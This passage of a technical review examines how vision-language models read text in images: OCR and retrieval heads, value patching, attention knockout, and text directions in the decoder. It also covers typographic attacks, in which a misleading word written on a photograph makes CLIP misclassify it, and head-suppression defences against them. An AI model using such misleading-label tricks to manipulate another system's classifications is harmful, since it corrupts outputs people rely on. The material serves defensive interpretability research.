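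Later layers may also counteract the patch. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer in a language model, another can increase its effect to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost contribution. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such components constantly oppose a signal, roughly in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on as backups. On this account, weakening the signal also weakens the opposition.

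Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four text-only models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later units, such as individual neurons, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. They picked units linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold more widely. If Qwen2-VL-2B has units that similarly oppose the signal for characters, they would cancel part of the patch's effect, and the measured shift would understate what the heads pass on.

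Patching more heads would help distinguish these explanations. Feucht and colleagues changed the output word by redirecting 10% of all heads, while Huangfu and colleagues patched only 4% to 5%. If the output switched to "8" once the patch included all 20 top OCR heads, or the top 50, the missing signal would lie mostly in heads that the original patch left out. If the output never switched, even with the glyph's values replaced in every head at that step, the signal would more likely come from earlier positions.

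### Blocking the path from the evidence

Another way to test the flow of information is to stop one position from attending to another. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) used this technique, called attention knockout, between the image, the question and the last position before the answer. A large drop in performance means the model relied on information flowing directly between those positions.

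The more precise test by Li and colleagues, described earlier, is a narrow version of this. It blocked only the 58 selected heads from accessing the evidence, and only at the question and answer tokens. The model then found about a fifth of the texts and none of the pictures.

Value patching changes what the path carries, while knockout closes the path. Knockout can therefore show that the model depends on the path, but not whether it depends on the identity of the evidence, its location or both. Knockout also leaves other routes open, since the 58 heads can still carry information from the evidence to later parts of the document, and all other heads can read the evidence directly. The correct answers that remained in the text task may have come through these routes.

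The result also depends on whether attention is blocked before or after the softmax. In the toy head from the "bike" example, the word patch receives 0.936 of the attention and the foliage 0.047. Removing the word patch before the softmax makes the remaining weights grow to sum to one, so the foliage gets 0.731 and the head adds 2.19 to "tree". If the word patch's weight is set to zero after the softmax, the head adds only 0.14 to "tree". Blocking before the softmax can therefore add false content as well as remove the right content. *What's in the Image?* blocks attention this way. Li and colleagues avoided the problem when they removed whole heads, because they zeroed the weights after the softmax.

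Their knockout result has weaker controls than their head removals, because they compare it only with the intact model. Blocking the same paths in 58 random heads would show how much of the drop depends on which heads are blocked. The score of zero for pictures is also lower than one would expect if the model had only lost access to the evidence, since the task is to choose the matching picture from several candidates and guessing would sometimes succeed. The blocked model may have stopped giving usable answers or become biased towards wrong ones.

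The evidence in these two tasks was either ordinary text or a picture to match. Li and colleagues also had a version with the text rendered as an image but do not report the knockout for it. The result therefore supports a direct route from evidence to answer in general, but it supports such a route for reading printed characters only indirectly.

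## Where the characters themselves are recognized

Value patching did not show whether the content that a decoder head copies from a visual token already identifies a "3" or only describes its shape. The model could recognize the character in the vision encoder, at the image positions in decoder layers before the heads read from them, or at the text position in later layers, after the heads have copied its shape.

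### Text inside the vision encoder

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from a CLIP model. CLIP pairs this encoder with a text encoder and is trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The image encoder has one extra position, the class token, whose final vector summarises the whole picture. To classify a picture, a researcher compares that vector with the vectors for phrases naming each category and picks the closest.

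This training also teaches CLIP to read, which makes it vulnerable to misleading labels. If someone writes "Goose" on a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took photographs from 100 categories and wrote the name of a wrong category on each to find out where in the encoder the written word appears. At every layer they trained two linear probes, classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Both probes used the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word.

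The probe for the object became gradually more accurate from layer to layer. The probe for the written word had low accuracy in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network, reaching over 99% at the final layer. Five models of different sizes showed the same pattern. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLPs tended to lower it, so attention heads seem to bring the word to the class token.

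The sharp rise shows when information about the word reaches the class token, but the image patches may have contained that information earlier. The probe also only had to distinguish 100 known labels, which a model might do from a word's length and outline without identifying each letter.

*Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on visual input from different CLIP layers, a setup closer to how vision-language models use CLIP. Deep layers were essential for reading text, while shallow and middle layers did better on counting and locating objects. If the decoder could easily recognise characters from fine visual detail, shallow layers should have been enough for reading, so much of the text processing seems to happen late in the encoder.

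### Switching off CLIP's text heads

Hufe and colleagues then looked for the heads that bring text to the class token. For each head and image, they computed

text share = (class token's attention to patches with text) / (its attention to all patches)

and added up the results over 10,000 photographs with text along the bottom edge. If the class token gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.3 to the text and 0.2 to other patches, the text share is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In the smallest model, a few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network. A head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also score well, so the researchers used the score only to decide the order in which to test the heads:

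1. Take the next head in the ranking and set its contribution to the class token to zero, along with those of the heads already selected.
2. Measure how often the model names the right object, both with and without misleading labels.
3. Skip the head if accuracy on the mislabelled images does not improve.
4. Otherwise select it, unless accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point or more compared with the intact model. In that case, stop.
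5. Also stop after a run of about ten skipped heads.

The last column below shows the effect on recognising a printed word from a short list of candidates.

| Model | Heads selected | Objects, misleading labels | Objects, ordinary images | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | −30.5 points |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | −30.3 points |
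| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | −12.2 points |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | −13.7 points |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | −20.4 points |

The heads matter far more for text than for objects. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.7 points, for ViT-L on a test of aircraft types. It also helped a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one dataset, misleading text lowered this model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

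ViT-bigG still recognised 54.5% of the printed words without the selected heads, so some text reaches the class token by other routes. Detecting the text and blurring it was a better defence in all five models (79.6% against 68.8% in ViT-G), so the experiment is more valuable for what it shows about the mechanism.

In a further test, the researchers changed only where the selected heads attend. The written label lost influence when they moved the class token's attention from the patches to the token itself, and gained influence when they moved it towards the patches. The heads therefore carry text from the patches to the class token, much as OCR heads carry it from visual tokens to the output. The patches must already contain information about the word, so the heads do not show where recognition begins.

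### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs images with known categories, and it ranks heads by where they attend rather than by what they output. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no category labels and uses the heads' outputs. It trains a sparse dictionary for the heads in the last fifth of CLIP's layers. The dictionary breaks each head's output into many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to ducks and another to printed words.

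They then used two scores to find heads whose features respond mainly to text. The first, the clarity score, is the average CLIP similarity between all pairs of the images that most activate a feature. Pictures of ducks resemble one another, but a shop sign, a book cover and a watermarked landscape have little in common except text, so a low score suggests a text feature. This score needs neither category labels nor added text.

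The second score measures how much the text patches contribute to a feature. Let aⱼ be the class token's attention to position j, and gⱼ how strongly the value at that position matches the feature. The head activates the feature by b = Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ. The effect of slightly raising the attention score at position j, before the softmax, is

attribution at j = aⱼ (gⱼ − b)

Suppose a text patch gets 0.2 of the attention and has a match of 5, while a patch of sky gets 0.8 and has a match of 0. Then b = 1, and the attributions are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for the text and 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 for the sky. Liu and colleagues keep only positive attributions, average them separately over text and other patches, and compute the text's share of the two averages. That share is 1 in this example, while Dyslexify's attention measure would be 0.2. The researchers know where the text is because they add it to the images.

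A head's score is the average over its features. The researchers selected heads with unusually low clarity or unusually high text attribution for their layer. In those heads, they moved all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself. They also tried an adaptive version that does this only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. The table shows accuracy at naming objects, averaged over five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are existing sets of images with misleading text, often on sticky notes.

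| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity score, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Disentangling. With the clarity score, the largest model lost 3.3 points on ordinary images, and the adaptive version reduced that loss to 0.4. Liu and colleagues also tried 20 random sets of late heads in each model. On images with added text, the average effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. The heads selected by clarity beat the best random set in all five models, although only by 0.2 points in the largest.

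In one control relevant to character recognition, the researchers replaced the added words with scrambled glyphs. The text attribution score still ranked the heads similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. The score therefore finds heads that respond to anything that looks like writing. In ViT-B, even a blank border around the picture gave a fairly informative ranking, so some of its heads may respond to borders in general.

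The features inside the heads can be more specific, responding to particular words. In a test with 100 different words, 69% of the text features in layer 11 of ViT-B responded most strongly to sets of ten images in which at least five showed the same word. So late CLIP heads pass on information that distinguishes one word from another, although the selection method would also have picked heads that only detected the presence of writing.

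### What reaches the decoder

These interventions protect the class token, but vision-language models usually pass the patch vectors to the decoder. Liu and colleagues therefore applied their method to the encoders of seven such models, setting the selected heads' outputs to zero at every position. The models answered multiple-choice questions about images that contained misleading text.

The gains were much smaller. On the hardest questions, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 64.5% to 66.1% and Gemma 3 12B from 46.1% to 47.5%, while InternVL3.5-8B did not improve. In a separate run on Gemma 3, random heads from the same layers worked as well as the selected ones on the easy and medium questions, but on the hard questions the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. A few heads may be an important route for text into CLIP's class token, but there is little sign of a similar bottleneck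 in the patches the decoder receives.

Image patches seem to carry text in a form the decoder can use immediately. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) shrank short strings until each fitted into one patch. The model could still read strings such as "Fu", "Ty" and "Jack", but it was much less accurate on strings that its vocabulary splits into several tokens, such as "tT" and "gb".

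The four-letter "Jack" was easier than the two-letter "gb". If the visual token held only letter shapes, the longer word should have been harder. The result makes more sense if the encoder and projector had already turned the image into something close to a vocabulary token. However, "Jack" is also a common word that a model could guess from a blurred outline, and the test used only a few dozen strings.

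Fan and colleagues also tested how much the decoder needs to process the visual tokens. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which either attention or the MLPs added nothing at the image positions, though the text positions could still attend to them.

| Version | Reading text | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.9 | 54.0 |
| No attention updates at image positions | 35.4 | 37.2 |
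| No MLP updates at image positions | 35.4 | 50.6 |

Reading scores fell by only 1.5 points in each case, so this model can do without most of the decoder's work at the image positions. Feucht and colleagues also found linguistic information in visual tokens as they enter the decoder. But LLaVA-1.5 already read text poorly, and the altered versions may have learned during training to do the same work elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the recognition happens at the text positions after the heads have read the image.

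*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tried to reconstruct short codes on a page from the visual tokens alone. Reconstructions from Qwen3-VL and InternVL tokens showed where the code was but recovered none of the 24 strings. Reconstructions from Gemma 4 and Fuyu, which have no separate vision encoder, recovered 21 and 22 of the 24 strings, respectively.

The encoders seem to discard the exact strokes. Since models such as Qwen3-VL can still read, their visual tokens probably represent characters in a more abstract form that the reconstruction method could not decode. A model without an encoder has to recognise characters in the decoder, so where recognition happens depends partly on the architecture.

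### Removing text from the decoder's vectors

Steinberg and Gal looked for text inside the decoder by comparing photographs with copies from which they had painted out the text. The photographs came from EgoTextVQA, a set of first-person images with signs, labels and screens. An image-editing model filled in each text region to match its surroundings. At every layer ℓ, they computed the difference between the decoder's vectors for the two versions:

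Δhℓ = hℓ(original) − hℓ(text painted out)

They did this for 315 images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. To remove the first N directions from a vector, they computed

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pcᵢ) pcᵢ, for i = 1 to N

where each pcᵢ is a direction of length one. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and the text direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part of the vector along the text direction is gone and the rest is unchanged. They applied this to every visual and text token, while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote the answer.

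In Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction alone accounted for 72.9% of the variation at layer 17. The researchers learned the directions from EgoTextVQA and also tested them on OCRBench, a general reading benchmark, and InfoVQA, which asks about infographics. The next table shows where removing directions hurt reading most, with the depth in the decoder as a percentage in brackets.

| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
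|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −69.6 points, layer 18 (50%) | −30.8, layer 30 (83%) | −22.0, layer 4 (11%) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −62.4, layer 26 (93%) | −20.0, layer 26 (93%) | −72.0, layer 26 (93%) |
| Phi-4 | −44.3, layer 8 (25%) | −4.0, layer 1 (3%) | −18.0, layer 10 (31%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | −75.3, layer 2 (6%) | −69.0, layer 2 (6%) | −29.0, layer 17 (49%) |

Steinberg and Gal attribute the different depths on EgoTextVQA to how each model receives the image. Qwen3-VL adds visual information in several early layers, which may delay text processing, while Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 receive it all at once. Qwen3-VL-8B fits this account, since its peak is at layer 17 of 36. The 2B model fits less well because its largest drop comes near the end, although it also has a sensitive region in the earlier layers.

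The shifts between datasets are stronger evidence against a fixed reading stage. In Qwen3-VL-4B, peak sensitivity moves from the middle of the decoder to near the end for OCRBench and near the beginning for InfoVQA. The most sensitive layer often changes with the kind of text, even though the directions still transfer.

### Effects on counting and other tasks

If the directions carry only text, removing them should leave other abilities intact. The researchers tested counting, spatial reasoning and general questions about photographs:

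| Model | Removed | Counting | Spatial reasoning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 directions, layers 17–19 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 directions, layers 17–19 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 5 directions, layer 12 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 3 directions, layer 8 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
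| InternVL3.5-4B | 1 direction, layer 2 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

Counting improved in four of the five models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest gain was 6.9 points, which came from removing three directions from layers 16 to 20. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text competes with other visual information for space in the residual stream. The evidence for this is uncertain, because they tried many settings and some made counting much worse. The paper also gives conflicting results for several settings. For layer 19 alone, one table implies a gain of 4.8 points and another lists 0.2.

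The losses are more useful for locating where text is processed. In InternVL3.5, removing a single direction at layer 2 also severely damaged spatial reasoning, so the drop in reading accuracy there may reflect a general loss of vision. Removing five directions from layers 19 to 22 lowered reading accuracy by 73.2 points, nearly as much as the largest single-layer loss, at layer 2, but changed the other three scores by less than 4 points. By this test, text is easier to separate from other information in the second half of this decoder.

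Steinberg and Gal also searched for individual heads using a selectivity ratio:

selectivity ratio = attention to text regions / attention to background regions

The 93 heads whose removal lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's reading accuracy by only 8.2 points were those with a ratio above 1. The loss may have been small partly because the heads were not very selective. The highest ratio was 1.41, and the twentieth highest was 1.10. A head that attends 10% more to text than to background could easily have another main function.

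### Does painting out text isolate the characters?

The directions do not seem to come from flaws in the edited images. Two other ways of hiding the text, including a simple blur, gave similar results. When the researchers instead painted over random regions that matched the text regions in number, size and shape, the first direction accounted for only 12.3% of the variation, and removing the directions lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 points.

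But painting out a word removes more than the identity of its characters. It also hides that there is any writing, where it is, how large it is and what it means. The random regions do not control for this, because they contain no writing.

That one direction dominates suggests that much of the difference reflects the presence of text. A single direction is poorly suited to representing dozens of characters, because a vector can vary along it only in amount. One direction would be enough to mark a patch as "text", and OCR heads could use that mark to find the right patches. Removing it could then stop the model from reading even if the patches still encoded the characters' identities. The smaller directions may carry some information about identity, but the experiment cannot separate this from information about the presence of text.

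A better comparison would replace the word with another in the same place. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, did something close to this with pairs of plain images showing different words. As Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated its answer, they replaced the visual tokens at one layer with those from the other image, leaving all other layers unchanged. Both images contained text, so they differed mainly in which word they showed.

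The swap had its greatest effect at layer 22 of 28, where it changed the output in 92.8% of cases. Shi and colleagues counted any change, so some of the changed outputs may have been errors rather than the other word. In a second test, hiding the image from the last four layers of the decoder lowered the OCRBench score from 82.2 to 76.3, and hiding it from the last eight lowered it to 5.5. Scores on science questions with pictures barely changed in either case.

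This decoder evidently takes the word from the image quite late, but it may not recognise the characters there. The swap affects what the text positions can read from the visual tokens at that layer, and those tokens may have encoded the word long before any head read it. The late peak therefore fits Fan and colleagues' finding that reading needs little processing at the image positions, although the two studies used different models.

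### Characters that share the same heads

Baek and colleagues tested whether the decoder heads involved in reading differ by character. They replaced the passkey in their reading test with a single digit or letter and listed the five heads in Qwen2-VL-7B with the highest OCR scores for each character. "1" and "i" shared four of their top five heads, and "9", "g" and "q" shared three. They conclude that OCR heads encode visual similarity and use it to extract text.

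The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because head 8 in layer 3 and head 8 in layer 14 are in the top five for both groups ("1" and "i", and "9", "g" and "q"). Even "1" and "g", which look quite different, therefore share at least two heads. Showing that similar shapes share more heads than other characters do would require the average overlap for all pairs, which Baek and colleagues do not report.

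The scoring rule could also produce some of the overlap. "1" and "i" are both narrow, so their boxes may select similar evidence patches, and the same heads could score well for both without responding to their shapes.

Even a real effect of shape would not show that recognition happens in the decoder. In their appendix, Baek and colleagues suggest that similar characters produce similar vectors in the vision encoder, which then activate the same decoder heads. If so, the similarity comes from the encoder. The OCR score cannot rule this out because it does not measure what a head passes on.

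The model also has to write "1" for one image and "i" for the other. If the same heads read both, the difference must lie mainly in the content they pass on or in other parts of the model. Swapping the values of a "1" and an "i" in the four shared heads would show whether those heads carry the difference. A probe on the visual tokens at the decoder's input would show whether the encoder already distinguishes the two characters.

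## Whether OCR heads are retrieval heads

A retrieval head finds a word in earlier text and helps the model repeat it. An OCR head does much the same with a word in an image, so a model could use one set of heads for both jobs. Baek and colleagues consider the two groups distinct, while Huangfu and colleagues find that they are largely the same. The two studies report their results on different scales, and applying the same measure to both removes part of the contradiction.

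### The evidence for separate heads

Baek and colleagues ran their passkey and needle tests with the long text supplied either as text or as images. They scored the heads in each version and compared the two resulting sets using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)

The similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no heads in common. Two sets of 20 heads that share 10, or half of each set, have a similarity of 10/30 = 0.33.

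For heads that scored above 0.1, the similarity was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. Narrower score bands gave even lower values, such as 0.076 for heads above 0.5 in Qwen2-VL-7B. These bands exaggerate the difference, because a head that scores 0.55 on one test and 0.45 on the other counts as a mismatch.

Baek and colleagues found that, on average, 91.3% more heads took part in reading text in images than in copying text. OCR heads also seemed to be active more steadily. The researchers compared each head's average score with its activation frequency, the share of tests in which it registers a hit on any token of the answer. If the passkey is "1234" and a head registers a hit only on the "1", the test counts as 1 toward its activation frequency but 0.25 toward its average score. The two measures often differed widely for retrieval heads but only slightly for OCR heads.

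The scoring rules could account for both findings. The image version counts attention to any part of the answer, so a head that keeps attending to the "1" while the model writes all four digits scores 1.0. The same behaviour scores only 0.25 in the text version, so the head would look less steady there. The looser rule for images would also let more heads pass the threshold.

Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Baek and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-7B write out its reasoning before answering questions about text in images. They measured OCR scores while it wrote the reasoning, and retrieval scores for copying the answer from that reasoning:

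| Heads | Average OCR score | Average retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 OCR heads | 0.400 | 0.012 |
| Top 10 retrieval heads | 0.293 | 0.471 |

The top retrieval heads also read from the image, but the top OCR heads almost never copied from the text. Baek and colleagues conclude that OCR heads are specialised and retrieval heads have several roles. However, when the model writes its final answer, the same word may appear in both the image and the reasoning, and a head can attend most strongly to only one of them. A head that can copy text but attends most strongly to the image at this step would get a retrieval score of zero. Repeating the final step without the image would show whether the OCR heads can copy the word from the text.

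### The evidence for shared heads

Huangfu and colleagues searched for retrieval heads in two general models, using the original design of 600 needle tests per model. They found 31 among the 336 heads of Qwen2-VL-2B and 30 among the 448 heads of Qwen3-VL-2B. They compared the ranking of heads from these tests with the rankings from transcribing text, tables and formulas.

One of their measures is the Spearman correlation, which shows how similarly two tests rank all the heads. If no heads are tied, it is

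ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of heads and dᵢ is the difference between head i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1. If two tests rank four heads in the same order except that the top two change places, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The next table gives the results, with the top-20 overlaps also converted to Jaccard similarity.

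| Model and content | Spearman | Shared heads in top 20 | Jaccard of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, text | 0.846 | 13 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, tables | 0.886 | 17 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, formulas | 0.677 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, text | 0.835 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, tables | 0.859 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, formulas | 0.806 | 13 | 0.48 |

Two random sets of 20 heads would share about one head in either model (20 × 20/336 = 1.2, or 20 × 20/448 = 0.9). This baseline is somewhat too low, because high-scoring heads of both kinds may cluster in the same layers. But even if both sets came from the same third of Qwen2-VL-2B's heads, they would share only 3.6 heads on average by chance.

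The rank correlations are weaker evidence than the top-20 overlap that the most active heads are the same. Many heads do almost nothing in either task, and agreement about those heads alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose the same 168 of Qwen2-VL-2B's 336 heads score zero on both tests, and the orders of the other 168 on the two tests are unrelated. If tied heads are given their average rank, the correlation would still be about 0.86.

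*Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-4B by their attention to relevant evidence in photographs, videos and documents. The rankings from four datasets correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.92. Most of the correlations between transcription and text retrieval are in the same range, although inactive heads could inflate both sets of figures.

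### The two results on one scale

The Jaccard values of 0.48 to 0.74 are still well above those of Baek and colleagues. But taking the top 20 heads makes both sets the same size, while Baek and colleagues included every head above a threshold. When one set is larger, the similarity stays below 1 even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

Suppose there are n retrieval heads and r times as many OCR heads. The share of retrieval heads that are also OCR heads is then

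shared heads / n = J(1 + r) / (1 + J)

The table shows this formula's results for the two published values, first with sets of equal size (r = 1) and then with the average size difference that Baek and colleagues report (r = 1.913).

| Assumption | Qwen2-VL-7B (J = 0.347) | InternVL2-8B (J = 0.133) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sets: share of each set found in the other | 52% | 23% |
| OCR set 91.3% larger: retrieval heads that are OCR heads | 75% | 34% |
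| OCR set 91.3% larger: OCR heads that are retrieval heads | 39% | 18% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because the 91.3% is an average and the set sizes vary by model. If there were 91.3% more OCR heads than retrieval heads, the similarity could not exceed 1/1.913 = 0.52 even if every retrieval head were also an OCR head. A similarity of 0.347 is therefore compatible with substantial sharing in Qwen2-VL-7B. InternVL2-8B has much less overlap on any of these assumptions.

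The figures that Huangfu and colleagues give for heads above their thresholds allow a closer comparison:

| Model and content | OCR heads | Retrieval heads | Shared | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, text | 13 | 31 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, tables | 16 | 31 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, formulas | 7 | 31 | 6 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, text | 27 | 30 | 20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, tables | 26 | 30 | 22 | 0.65 |
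| Qwen3-VL-2B, formulas | 18 | 30 | 15 | 0.45 |

For text in Qwen2-VL-2B, the similarity is 0.38, close to the 0.347 that Baek and colleagues found in the larger model of the same family. The similarity for formulas is lower, even though six of the seven OCR heads are retrieval heads. The choice between thresholds and ranks therefore explains much of the apparent disagreement, although the similarities in Qwen3-VL-2B remain higher.

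Jaccard values can also be similar when the larger group is different. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 92% of the OCR heads for text are retrieval heads, but only 39% of the retrieval heads are OCR heads. In the illustration for Qwen2-VL-7B with unequal sets, these proportions are roughly reversed. Most of the smaller group lies inside the larger one in both cases, but the larger group is OCR heads in Baek and colleagues' results and retrieval heads in Huangfu and colleagues'.

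The scoring rules probably contribute to this reversal. Huangfu and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires a head to follow the characters being written, and under that rule reading no longer involves more heads than copying. Differences in tasks and models may also contribute.

### Removing one kind of head and testing the other task

A head can be in both sets without mattering for both tasks. Huangfu and colleagues therefore removed the top retrieval heads and tested transcription, then removed the top OCR heads and tested retrieval. They tested retrieval on a needle they had not used to select the heads and scored it by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's output.

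| Heads removed | Task and measure | Qwen2-VL-2B, 20 heads removed | Qwen3-VL-2B, 27 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Text, NED | 0.111 → 0.623 | 0.012 → 0.166 |
| Retrieval | Tables, TEDS | 0.672 → 0.160 | 0.622 → 0.126 |
| Retrieval | Formulas, CDM | 0.961 → 0.350 | 0.970 → 0.528 |
| OCR, chosen on text | Retrieval, recall | 0.906 → 0.356 | 1.000 → 0.967 |
| OCR, chosen on tables | Retrieval, recall | 0.906 → 0.400 | 1.000 → 0.406 |
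| OCR, chosen on formulas | Retrieval, recall | 0.906 → 0.250 | 1.000 → 0.339 |

In Qwen2-VL-2B, the damage is large in both directions. Huangfu and colleagues do not report random controls for these tests, but they removed layer-matched random heads from this model in another experiment. Doing so raised the NED for text by only 0.068 and lowered the CDM for formulas by 0.007, so general damage is unlikely to explain the much larger effects on text and formulas. The result for tables is less clear, because removing random heads lowered TEDS by 0.220, nearly half the 0.512 drop from removing the retrieval heads.

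The results for Qwen3-VL-2B are more mixed. When the researchers removed its top 20 OCR heads for text, tables or formulas, retrieval did not change. They then removed 27 of its 448 heads, to match the proportion (6%) of 20 in 336. Removing the 27 table or formula heads made retrieval fail most of the time, but removing the 27 text heads lowered recall by only 0.033.

Removing the text heads had a surprisingly weak effect, given that the top 20 text heads include 15 of the model's top 20 retrieval heads. The model could evidently complete this retrieval test without those 15, perhaps because it has enough other retrieval heads that recall falls only when a few particular ones are removed. The top 20 formula heads include only 13 of the top 20 retrieval heads, yet removing 27 formula heads had a much larger effect. The number of shared heads is therefore a poor guide to how much one task depends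 on the heads for the other.

In this model, the OCR heads also matter more for reading text than the retrieval heads do. Removing 20 OCR heads raised the NED from 0.012 to 0.409, while removing 27 retrieval heads raised it only to 0.166. This resembles what Baek and colleagues found when they masked heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, where OCR heads mattered for questions about document images but hardly at all for questions about text.

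Both studies thus have some evidence of specialisation. Huangfu and colleagues describe the correspondence between OCR heads and retrieval heads as substantial but incomplete, and regard OCR heads as the part of a broader retrieval-and-copy mechanism that is active during transcription. The ablations fit this description fairly well in Qwen2-VL-2B. In Qwen3-VL-2B, they show that transcribing and retrieving text share some important heads, but not that the two tasks depend on the same set of heads.

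### The same sentence as text and as an image

Comparing transcription with a needle test changes both the task and the form of the input. Li and colleagues changed only the form. They hid the same sentence in a long input, either as text or as an image of the text, and asked the same question about it. For comparison, they also hid pictures that the model had to match. For each task, they selected the top 5% of heads by attention from the question to the evidence. They then measured the overlap between two sets as the fraction of heads in one that were also in the other.

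| Comparison | Average overlap | Range | Approximate Jaccard of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and text rendered as an image | 0.79 | 0.50–0.92 | 0.65 |
| Text and pictures | 0.51 | 0.18–0.64 | 0.34 |

The averages cover six models and five input lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05. The heads that find a sentence in an image therefore overlap with those that find the same sentence in text much more than chance would predict. They also overlap with the text heads more than the heads for pictures do, although pictures and rendered text both reach the decoder as visual tokens. Which heads find the evidence seems to depend more on what it contains than on whether it arrives as text or as an image.

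The overlap of 0.51 between text and pictures converts to a Jaccard similarity of 0.34, almost the same as that between OCR and retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B. Li and colleagues call this partial sharing, while Baek and colleagues take a nearly identical number as evidence of distinct groups. They disagree partly about how much overlap counts as "the same heads".

Turning text into an image changes which heads are selected more than using other examples does. The sets for text and for rendered text have an overlap of 0.79, whereas each set kept 92% to 98% of its heads when Li and colleagues repeated the selection with other examples in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B. Lengthening the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens had a larger effect, leaving only 71% of the text-retrieval heads in place. Raising the share of images in the surrounding material from zero to 40% had a smaller effect, with an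 overlap of 0.87 for text retrieval, averaged over three models.

These results concern how a model finds written evidence, not how it transcribes it, because the scores measure attention from the question.

Feucht and colleagues select OCR heads by their output and draw a looser parallel. Their top OCR heads attend to different things depending on the request. The researchers liken this to filter heads in text-only models, which retrieve the items in a text that fit a request. Similar behaviour does not by itself show that the same heads do both jobs.

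Other researchers separate finding written evidence from reading it. *VERA* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B long documents rendered as images and scored each head by its attention to the relevant passage as the model began its answer. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads visual evidence retrieval heads and describe them as distinct from OCR heads. Removing the top five lowered F1 by an average of 4.10 points across four question-answering datasets, compared with 0.45 for five OCR heads and 0.66 for five random heads.

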